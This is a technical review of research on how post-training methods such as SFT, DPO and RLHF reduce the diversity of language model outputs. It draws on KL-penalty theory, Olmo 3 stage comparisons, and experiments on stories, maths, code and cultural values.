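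For example, the starting model might use one of two equally good variants 70% of the time. With α at 0.57, the formula then predicts a split of about 79/21 when β is 1 and more than 99/1 when β is 0.1.

These numbers can't be used as a forecast, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from per-token averages and a helpfulness scale, while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer and the scale of the actual reward. In a 200-token answer, swapping one word changes the average log-probability by only 1/200 as much as it changes the total. If raters respond to the average, the same α turns 70/30 into 70.5/29.5 at a β of 0.1, and into about 75/25 at 0.01. The HelpSteer estimate is therefore compatible with both almost complete regularisation of a single word choice and almost none.

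The direction of typicality bias's effect is easier to test than its size, because the bias can only strengthen whichever variant the starting model already favours. In the invented family A, the base model omitted "that" 57% of the time and the tuned model 8%. Typicality bias would have raised the omission rate, so this fall would need another cause, such as raters or example answers that favour formal prose.

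### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Raters disagree about which answer is better. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55% of the votes, and three other policies share the rest. A model that recommends a higher minimum wage 99% of the time would misrepresent the respondents' views.

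Their calculation starts from the standard way of fitting a reward model, which assumes that the odds of a rater preferring one answer to another are exp(R(y₁) − R(y₂)). If a share p of raters prefers y₁, the best-fitting reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). Putting that gap into the ratio formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

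If 80% of raters prefer y₁, the odds are 4 to 1. When β is 0.1, the formula raises these odds to the tenth power, making them just over a million to one. If the model starts out equally likely to produce either response, RLHF or DPO would in theory make it produce the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to powers between 10 and 100.

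They extend the argument to synonyms and suggest that the optimum would use one of two words nearly all the time even if raters had no strong preference. This isn't true if raters are exactly indifferent, since p = 50% leaves the starting odds unchanged, but a small imbalance is enough if β is low. With equal starting probabilities, a 51/49 split among raters becomes 60/40 at a β of 0.1 and 98/2 at a β of 0.01.

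Grammar poses a further problem because people may not use the form they judge to be better. A group of speakers could leave out "that" in most of their own sentences but still pick the sentence with "that" when asked which is better English. A reward model trained on these choices would then learn an almost unanimous preference for the form the speakers use less often.

Amplifying the majority also has a benefit. In HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues use, raters disagree 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. If most raters spot a factual mistake and a few miss it, a model that always follows the majority serves users better than one that repeats the mistake as often as raters missed it. But the formula does not distinguish careless votes from real differences of opinion.

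### Two ways to change the objective

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty itself, which combines two quantities:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \beta\,H(\pi) - \beta\,H(\pi, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model. H(π, π_base), the cross-entropy, is low when the tuned model's answers are ones that the starting model also considers likely. A developer who lowers β to gain reward therefore also weakens the only term that favours variety. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight. They call this weight α, but η avoids confusion with typicality bias. The optimum becomes

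$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\eta}\right).$$

Setting η equal to β gives the ordinary optimum. Setting η to 1 turns an 80/20 preference into an 80/20 split if the starting probabilities are equal.

In the main test, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. The new method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO at higher sampling temperatures, on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. Quality still declined as diversity rose, and the best settings lay somewhere between ordinary DPO and proportional representation. In a separate test on grade-school maths, with 128 attempts per problem, the method beat ordinary DPO by 10% on the hardest problems. DPO did better on the easy and medium ones, where a model gains little from trying many approaches.

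GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. In their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in each batch, the algorithm picks the one with the highest starting probability, z, as an anchor. It then gives every good answer y the reward

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{base}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\right],$$

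and leaves the rewards of other answers alone. The less likely a good answer was at the start, the larger its bonus. In the optimum, the bonus exactly cancels π_base(y), so all good answers end up with the same probability.

The simplest experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2, with either answer earning full reward. Under ordinary training, all runs but one collapsed onto a single number. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often, and the output was still correct.

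The results for chat were more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts and counted how many functionally different answers it gave to creative questions. The better version of MARA averaged 4.62, compared with 3.96 and 3.88 for two standard algorithms and 4.01 before training, with standard errors of about 0.25. It also scored higher with a reward model not used in training. But the average distance in meaning between its answers, measured with embeddings, was 0.193, about the same as for the standard algorithms and below the 0.220 measured before training. In a drug-discovery task, MARA found about 4% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the existing method at the lower of two thresholds, but it did not clearly increase broader structural variety.

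Neither method is designed to match frequencies. In the earlier example of a 70/30 variant and raters who are indifferent to it, ordinary RLHF would ideally preserve the split. MARA would make two good answers that differ only in this variant equally likely, and Soft Preference Learning with η at 1 and β at 0.1 would bring them to 52/48. A more even split could suit a user who wants many ideas. But a model that used a rare dialect form half the time would sound no more like the dialect's speakers than a model that never used it.

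### Nonzero probability is not variety

Some authors have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, that a KL penalty rules out collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a system in which one model writes plausible but flawed reasoning steps and another learns to catch them. It includes a proof that the first model cannot collapse onto a few outputs. At the optimum, each output's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by an exponential. Both factors are always positive, so every output remains possible.

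The proof is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion about collapse. In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, the disfavoured answer also remains possible, with a probability of about 1 in 10^43 if the two answers started out equal. A billion people each asking the question a thousand times a day for a century would collect fewer than 10^17 answers and would almost certainly never see the disfavoured one. The 99.9999% majority in Slocum and colleagues' example leaves an entropy of about 0.00002 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for the 80/20 split among the raters.

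In mode collapse, almost all of the probability sits on one or a few outputs, though every other output can still have a tiny share. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* notes that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the penalty weight approaches zero. The paper uses a weight of 0.01 in training, at which a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward output by about 22,000.

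### Why training may miss the optimum

Real training changes a network's parameters in small steps, using a limited number of sampled answers. It can stop well before the odds approach 10^43, leaving the model more varied than the optimum. It can also leave the model collapsed further than the optimum.

Dymetman demonstrates the second outcome with a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid, and all earn the same reward. But the model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the third. It can reliably match the two only by keeping to a few sequences, such as those that repeat one token. With β at 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β at 0.1, it put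 97% on 000 alone. The ideal optimum would have given the six other valid sequences about half of the probability.

When Dymetman let the last choice depend on both earlier tokens, the model could represent the ideal optimum, but training from the base model still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a solution for a larger β made the collapse much milder, so the result depended on the path training took.

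Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation of how ties can break during training. They define the advantage of an answer, a(y), as its reward minus the model's current average reward. In a simplified setting with no KL penalty, the log of the odds between two answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \pi(y_1)\,a(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\,a(y_2).$$

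Suppose a model gives two right answers probabilities of 30% and 20%, and gets the problem wrong the rest of the time. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.5. Multiplying each right answer's probability by its advantage gives 0.15 and 0.10, so training increasingly favours the more common answer even though both earn the same reward. This drift slows as wrong answers become rarer, because the advantages shrink, but it never reverses.

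Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that a KL penalty merely opposes it. Their equation omits the penalty, which pushes the odds back toward their starting value, so it doesn't establish that collapse is inevitable when training includes one. Their experiments do show that collapse can occur in practice. In a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, 35 routes led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO, a standard algorithm, found both endpoints early but finished with nearly all of its routes leading to the first.

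They then trained language models, with a KL penalty, on puzzles with many valid solutions. After GRPO training, a model recovered 16% of the valid solutions to puzzles about cause and effect. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the batch raised this to 44%. In practice, then, training may not preserve all valid answers even if the reward treats them alike.

The formulas also take π_base as given, so they can't show how often the base model used a variant. Suppose a tuned model uses "needs washed" in 2% of the places where it could. The base model may have used it in 38% of those places and then been tuned with β at 0.1 and rewards 0.34 lower for that form. It may also have used the form 2% of the time from the start, with no difference in reward.

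Each optimum also applies to only one prompt. A request for western Pennsylvanian dialogue changes both the starting probabilities and the answers that raters would reward, so a prediction for ordinary questions does not establish whether the model can still write "needs washed" on request.

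## Comparing models before and after post-training

Researchers study the effects of post-training by sampling answers from one model at several stages of training and comparing them. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) did this for RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B, a model now long out of date, to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF with β at 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each version. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike, as measured by both wording and embedding distance. GPT-4 also judged the RLHF summaries to be better.

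A third measure uses a natural language inference classifier, which judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On this measure, the summaries were about as varied after RLHF as before.

Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. This seems to come from training on the reward, not just from which summaries the reward model scores highly. When Kirk and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries for each post, the chosen summaries varied across posts at least as much as ordinary SFT summaries did, in both wording and embedding distance.

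A larger β should preserve variety but reduce quality somewhat. When Kirk and colleagues raised β, both variety and quality fell. They do not explain why, but the result is one more sign that real training can end up far from the optimum.

The study compared RLHF only with SFT, not with the base model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. It also found no meaningful difference on general instructions, possibly because the measures suit short texts and the answers were long. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, examined the whole pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based training differ in how they affect the spread of next-word probabilities and the variety of finished texts.

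### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made the most detailed comparison so far in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish the weights from every stage of training. All have 7 billion parameters and descend from the same base model.

Three Think models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Three Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. Both groups then go through DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

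Karouzos and colleagues gave every model 15 tasks, including maths problems, news summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and deleted the reasoning before measuring anything, so the results cover only final answers. The table shows how the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

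| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model amount to about 3.4 different ones on average, compared with about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the finished Think model scores 1.3, so a user who reads a second answer will rarely find anything new in it.

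The −38 for Instruct is the combined effect of two rounds of SFT. The first round, which produced the Think SFT model, lost 62 points. The second started from that model and recovered 24 of them, with answers becoming more varied on 13 of the 15 tasks. Further fine-tuning on broader examples can therefore undo part of a collapse. Because Instruct was trained from the Think SFT model, Think and Instruct are not independent experiments on the same starting model.

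DPO then removed an average of 23 points from Instruct and only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little spread left to lose. The effect on Instruct varied widely between tasks. DPO removed 63 points on CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a program will output, and 2 points on WildBench, a set of real user requests. On GSM8K it added 21 points, and reinforcement learning then removed 37.

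Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine where the collapse happens, and they advise against SFT on the output of one or two teachers. They contrast their result with Guo and colleagues' benchmark, in which SFT had little effect on diversity. The advice is sensible and agrees with the prediction that SFT copies the mix in its examples. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because Instruct's examples also lack reasoning traces and include calls to external tools, and its DPO pairs differ from Think's. No run changed the data while keeping the starting model and everything else fixed.

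Most of the RL-Zero models had changed very little, and a model that still behaves like its base model will naturally keep most of its variety. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The 93% of variety that RL-Zero kept is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless and that SFT and DPO do all the damage.

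One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, solved about two thirds of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, at the first attempt. Its outputs overall were slightly more varied than the base model's, with an average distance of 0.44 compared with 0.41. But almost all of this variety involved programs that failed. The average distance between its correct programs was only 0.07, compared with 0.09 for the finished Instruct model.

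Temperature makes the size of the losses somewhat uncertain. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. At its recommended settings, the base model's average diversity rose from 0.32 to 0.37, so in this respect the study understates the gap between the base and post-trained models. But a low temperature also removes more variety from a model whose probabilities are already concentrated. At 0.6, a 60/40 choice between two words becomes 66/34 and loses about 5% of its entropy, while a 90/10 choice becomes 97.5/2.5 and loses nearly two thirds. This effect would exaggerate the gap, and Karouzos and colleagues report results at the recommended settings only for the base model.

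### More varied words, fewer meanings

The answers converged in meaning, but their wording often became more varied. On story prompts, the share of distinct n-grams, adjusted for length, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The n-gram measure rose on 10 of the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as varied phrasing of the same content.

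Some of the rise in the score may come from less repetition. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, note that base models often produce repetitive text when given a story prompt. A story that repeats one paragraph ten times has few distinct n-grams, so training that only stopped the repetition would raise the score, even if the tuned model had no more ways of expressing a given thought.

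Embedding distance can also miss disagreement between answers. On PRISM, the set of questions about contested values, Think's embedding distance fell by 78%, but its answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed. Think scored 1.04 on the inference-based measure, where 1 is neutral and higher values mean more contradiction, compared with 1.09 for the base model and 0.95 for Instruct. Two short essays on abortion can reach opposite conclusions but have similar embeddings because they share the same structure and tone. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a real range of views or only incoherence.

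### Switching off the reasoning

Writing out a chain of reasoning might push a model toward one answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues ran the Think models with an empty reasoning section, which made them answer immediately. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but diversity hardly changed (0.051 to 0.052). On PRISM, diversity rose from 0.09 to 0.10, still far below the base model's 0.41. They conclude that the loss of diversity is in the weights and that suppressing the reasoning does not reverse it on any task.

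Their own scores for summaries contradict the last part of that conclusion. Without reasoning, the diversity of Reddit summaries rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. For summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the base model. A second set of news summaries also became more varied.

This recovery meant little in practice because the summaries got worse. A judge model preferred Think's CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time when Think reasoned first, but only 50% of the time when it didn't. For Reddit posts, the rate fell from 38% to 13%. The Think models had learned to reason before answering, so skipping that step was unfamiliar to them, and much of the variety that came back may consist of mistakes. The evidence that the narrowing is in the weights is much better for maths and contested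 questions.

### Removed errors and lost alternatives

On six of the tasks a program can check whether an answer is correct. This allowed Karouzos and colleagues to measure diversity twice, once over all 16 answers (D_all) and once over the correct ones alone (D_correct). The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

$$\frac{D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{base}} - D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{tuned}}}{D_{\text{all}}^{\text{base}} - D_{\text{all}}^{\text{tuned}}}.$$

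The table below compares the base model's scores with those of the finished Instruct model. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, such as a word limit, and MBPP is a set of basic Python problems. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the published scores.

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
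| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues report the shares as 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. Most of these are close to the recalculated figures or somewhat lower, but the MBPP share is much lower than the 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think calculated from the published scores. Removed errors account for the other 38% in Instruct, so the paper may have swapped the two shares.

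Another of their measures also points to real narrowing on MBPP. It is the average distance between the syntax trees of correct programs, on a scale from 0 to 1. On MBPP it fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval it started at 0.59 and barely changed in Instruct.

The HumanEval result is the least reliable of the six. The paper gives the base model's success rate as 18% in one table and under 2% in another, and either way the model's score is based on few correct programs. The method is also flawed on every task because D_correct covers only the prompts for which a model gave at least two correct answers, so the averages for a weak base model and a strong tuned one come from different sets of prompts.

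Even with these reservations, the removal of errors can't explain all of the lost variety on most of the checkable tasks. This is clearest on IFEval, where many different paragraphs can meet a word limit and be acceptable, but the tuned models produce a much smaller range of them than the base model does.

### The case that little of value disappears

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that quality control and a change in how answers present information explain most of the apparent loss of diversity. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on 434 contested questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five answers to each. On the contested questions, the overlap in words between answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36, but the average answer grew from 37 words to 412.

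The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", and another sample might give the opposite answer. The chat model more often gave both sides in one answer. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different views appear across many samples, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. Overton pluralism is more useful to someone who asks only once.

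To check for lost useful content, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the chat model's answer covered everything in each base answer. Content that appeared only in a base answer was usually unhelpful. They also tried to make the base model write like the chat model by giving it example answers and a summary of what the chat model had said. On the open-ended questions, the best of five attempts overlapped with a chat answer about as much as two chat answers overlapped with each other (0.33 and 0.34). They take this as evidence that alignment selects from what the base model can already do. However, the summary supplied much of the content, so the test shows only that the base model can write such an answer from an outline.

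The argument works best for requests that one long answer can satisfy. An answer about the minimum wage can include the cases for and against, but a story can have only one ending, so a writer who wants ten different endings needs ten samples that differ. A model that always gives both sides may also be a poor fit for someone who wants to hear one side argued with conviction. Lake and colleagues limit their claim to question answering in English and to models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also note that their analysis can't detect views that the base model lacks.

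Shypula and colleagues defend preference tuning on different grounds. When writing code, tuned models produced a larger number of distinct working programs in a fixed number of attempts. Their working programs were less varied, but many more of their programs worked. This fits the MBPP results, where Instruct's programs were correct twice as often as the base model's but much more alike.

They found the same overall advantage on 100 story prompts. Stories don't have a pass mark, so GPT-4.1-mini scored their quality (V) and their similarity (Sim), both from 0 to 1. The diversity of a pair of stories is

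$$d(y_1, y_2) = V(y_1)\,V(y_2)\,\bigl(1 - \text{Sim}(y_1, y_2)\bigr).$$

Suppose two stories from a base model each score 0.4 for quality and have a similarity of 0.2. Their diversity is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.13. If two stories from a tuned model each score 0.9 for quality and have a similarity of 0.7, their diversity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.24. By this measure the tuned pair is almost twice as diverse, even though its stories are much more similar.

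This is reasonable if bad stories are worthless to the user. It also explains how Karouzos and colleagues could report a collapse in diversity using the same collection of story prompts. They found that 16 stories from the base model amounted to 6.9 different ones, and 16 from either finished model to 2.6. Yet a judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. The two studies agree that the stories got better and more alike, but disagree about how much quality should count toward diversity, which depends on what someone wants the stories for. A reader who wants one good story benefits from post-training, but an editor who reads hundreds of submissions written with help from tuned models will notice the similarities.

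### Why majority voting needs disagreement

A loss of variety can make a model's answers less accurate as well as less interesting. In majority voting, a user samples many answers to one question and keeps the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. A single attempt will probably be wrong, but a vote among 16 attempts will almost always be right, because the wrong answers split the remaining votes. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, voting makes that error even more likely.

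On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. Think was still much more accurate with a single attempt than the base model was with 16, so the loss of variety was worthwhile for anyone who wanted correct answers to these problems. The drawback is that using more computing time barely improves Think's accuracy.

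Comparing models that start at the same accuracy is fairer. Think with its reasoning switched off and an RL-Zero model trained on maths each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as varied, and voting added 15 points to its accuracy, compared with 7 for Think. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the variety of correct solutions determines how much a model gains from repeated sampling. That variety can't be the direct cause, since every correct solution to an algebra problem counts as the same vote, however it is worded. More likely, a model with more varied correct solutions has more varied attempts in general, including its errors.

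A user can run every program a model writes for a problem and keep one that works. With one attempt, Think solved 88% of the HumanEval problems and Instruct solved 81%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98% and Think 96%. Instruct's correct programs were also more varied in structure. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around popular misconceptions, voting lowered the finished Think model's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%.

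### Does SFT or DPO do more damage?

In Olmo 3, most of the loss on story prompts came with SFT, which removed 56 points in Think and left Instruct 49 points below the base model. DPO removed another 6 points in Think and 9 in Instruct. Peeperkorn and colleagues also used story prompts and models with 7 billion parameters, but they studied the earlier OLMo and OLMo 2 and found that DPO caused the largest loss.

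They had 50 human stories for each of 53 prompts, and gave both the base and the tuned model the first 20 tokens of one of these stories to continue, sampling at a temperature of 1. This kept the base models on task, though the human-written openings also added some variety. In all five model pairs, which also included Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the tuned model's stories were less diverse than the base model's on every measure they applied to stories from the same prompt.

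They also compared the models' stories with the human ones in embedding space. Precision is the share of a model's stories that fall within the region the human stories occupy, and recall is the share of human stories that fall within the model's region. Tuning raised precision and lowered recall, so the tuned models wrote more stories that could pass for typical human ones but covered less of the range of what people write.

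The disagreement about SFT and DPO probably reflects differences in data more than differences between the two methods. A stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left, and Olmo 3's SFT relied heavily on two teacher models. The studies also used different measures and prompts, so other explanations remain possible. Either way, a developer can't assume that replacing DPO with another method will solve the problem.

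The prompt's format also affects diversity. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave tuned models the same story request as plain text and inside the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Diversity typically fell further with the template than with plain text. Because the weights were identical in both conditions, some of the narrowness that users see must depend on a cue that the model is acting as an assistant. Suppressing the reasoning in Olmo 3 didn't test for this, because the models still answered as assistants.

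### Asking tuned models to sound like people

In all of these comparisons, models answered as an assistant or told a story. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether models can produce variety on request. They gave models part of a real conversation and had them write one participant's next turn. They tested seven pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 7 and 24 billion parameters. The conversations came from five collections, including Reddit threads and people's chats with AI assistants.

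They describe a base model as a mixture of speakers. If c is the conversation so far, u the next turn and z the unknown speaker with their mood, beliefs and aims, then

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

A short conversation is compatible with many speakers, so the distribution over speakers, p(z | c), is broad and the possible next turns vary widely. As the conversation continues, fewer speakers remain plausible and the mixture narrows. On this account, post-training replaces most of the mixture with one assistant whose manner hardly depends on the conversation, so a tuned model's responses would vary about as much as one person's.

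The results mostly support this account. Kang and colleagues used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that compares two sets of text and is close to 1 when they are statistically indistinguishable. On three of the collections, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 against human-written text, and the tuned models scored substantially lower. The base models predicted human turns about as well as their own, whereas the tuned models predicted their own turns very well and human turns much less well. On Reddit threads, every base model produced more variation across eight continuations of the same conversation than its tuned version did.

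In one task, a person or a model played a traveller with a private list of preferences, and the other speaker opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The person and the base model both replied that they were fine. The tuned model immediately asked for places that had outdoor seating and took precautions against COVID. Tuned models averaged about 3 to 7 preferences per turn, while people and base models averaged about 1. A designer who tested a booking system with tuned models as the travellers would not learn how it handles customers who have to be asked what they want.

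Conversations about bookings were an exception. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B used conversational moves, such as requests and thanks, at rates closer to people's than the base version did, but Kang and colleagues found no such advantage in sequences of two or more moves.

The tuned models received an explicit instruction to simulate the user, so the result shows more than a narrowing of their default behaviour. It is still weak evidence that they lost the ability, because the comparison used only one wording of the instruction, and the base models got the conversation in its natural format with no instruction. Better prompts might have closed some of the gap.

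In the most successful arrangement, a base model wrote several candidate turns and a tuned model chose one without changing it. The results were nearly as varied as the base model's own output and matched its MAUVE scores. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that using a reward model to select among SFT summaries did not reduce variety across posts.

There is much less room to argue about what counts as a good answer in tests of randomness than in stories or conversations. If someone asks for a random digit, each digit should have a 10% chance, and any departure from that is a fault. West and Potts (2025) compared models before and after alignment on this kind of ability and reported the outcome in their title, *Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity*. If a model always picks the same digit after alignment, the removal of bad answers can't explain why it stopped picking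 the others, since all ten digits are equally good answers.

Murthy and colleagues (2024) compared the associations that models make between concepts with those made by whole populations of people. Shypula and colleagues count this among the studies suggesting that models may not reflect the diversity of entire populations, but add that it remains unclear what this means for a model's ability to give a user varied and useful answers. For example, a model could associate every colour with the same mood that most people do and still suggest ten good plots for a novel.

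### What a survey of released models can establish

The Olmo 3 results come from one developer's model family at one size, and they may not carry over to the far larger models that most people use. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) surveyed aligned models of many families and sizes and found highly uniform output, as Karouzos and colleagues report. The sameness is therefore unlikely to be specific to one developer's training recipe.

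Comparing chat models with their base models can help explain why the chat models produce similar outputs. If twenty chat models all compare time to a river, their base models may already have favoured the image because they learned from much the same web pages. The developers may have bought SFT examples from the same suppliers or generated them with the same teacher. Raters at different companies may also have preferred responses that used the image. A survey of the chat models would give the same results in all three cases, but the base models would be as uniform as the chat models only in the first.

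Sameness between models is also different from sameness within one model. If twenty models each gave a single fixed answer, all of them different, a user of any one model would see no variety, although the group would produce twenty answers. If each model instead gave the same fifty answers, every user would see variety, but switching models would add no new answers. Post-training could cause either pattern. To measure how much it contributes, researchers need the base version of each model, which companies that sell closed models rarely release.

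## Experiments that apply the pressure deliberately

Released base and tuned models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which part of the training narrowed the output. A researcher who trains a model toward one kind of answer and changes nothing else can watch the output narrow and see what else is lost. Dierking and colleagues did this with cultural values, using questions that reasonable people answer either way.

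### Training a model to take one side

The questions came from CDEval, a collection of 2,953 everyday dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each has two answers, which represent opposite ends of one of Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which depends on how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. Others involve choosing between individual choice and loyalty to a group, or between deferring to a team leader and speaking up.

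Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model toward each end of every dimension, making 12 copies. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the other 1,536, which included every question about work or family. GPT-4.1 mini was already tuned, so its results show the effect of further one-sided training, not of all the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

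At intervals during training, they tested the copies' default answers, their ability to take either side on request, and their recognition of which answer expressed a given viewpoint. In the request and recognition tests, a copy passed a question only if it answered correctly for both viewpoints. A copy that guessed randomly would therefore pass 25% of the questions, and one that always chose the same side would pass none.

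Before SFT, Llama-3.1 could take either side when asked on 88% of the test questions and passed the recognition test on 76%. After three passes through the training data, the copies chose the trained side by default on practically every question. They could take either side on only 0.9% of questions and passed the recognition test on 11%. Much of the drop came early, with the share of questions on which they could take either side down to 27% after 48 updates. The results were almost the same for work and family, topics that the copies had never seen in training, so they had learned a general leaning and not just a list of answers.

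The leaning also appeared in the copies' written answers, although the training used only two-option questions. Another model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced and 7 was entirely on the trained side. The average default rose from 4.00 to 6.09.

In RLHF, a smaller β produced a stronger default, as the KL-penalised optimum predicts. Copies chose the trained side 52% of the time when β was 0.2, 69% when it was 0.05, and about 90% when it was 0.02. (The paper reports 1/β, so 0.2 appears there as 5.) These percentages are rough because they compare the probabilities of the answer labels "A" and "B", which together often had less than half of the total probability after RLHF.

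Dierking and colleagues also flipped some of the preference labels to imitate raters who disagree. With 75% of the labels on one side and β at 0.001, the default reached 93%, about the same as with unanimous labels. With 55% on one side, it reached 70%. Much of this amplification happened while the reward model was learning from the labels, before the KL penalty applied. When 75% of the labels favoured one side, the reward models gave that side the higher score on nearly every test question. When 55% did, the reward models favoured that side on an average of roughly two thirds of the test questions, based on the published scores, which is close to the 70% that the copies ended up with.

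The DPO results are more encouraging. GPT-4.1 mini took the trained side almost every time at every β, but when β was 2 it still passed more than 80% of the request and recognition questions. When β was 0.05, both scores fell below 25%. With a strong enough penalty, a developer could apparently train in the default it wanted and keep most of the model's ability to depart from it.

In prose, however, a stronger penalty didn't protect the RLHF copies. When asked to argue for a given side, their average score for agreement with the request was 4.31 out of 7 at a β of 0.1, and 5.38 at 0.001. The drop in agreement depended more on how long training lasted. Dierking and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

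### "Can't" or "won't"?

A copy that fails to argue for group loyalty may no longer be able to recognise which answer expresses it, or may recognise that answer and still give the other one. On most of the questions where copies failed to take the requested side, they also failed the recognition test. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" failures. "Won't" failures, where a copy recognised the right answer but didn't give it, were much less common.

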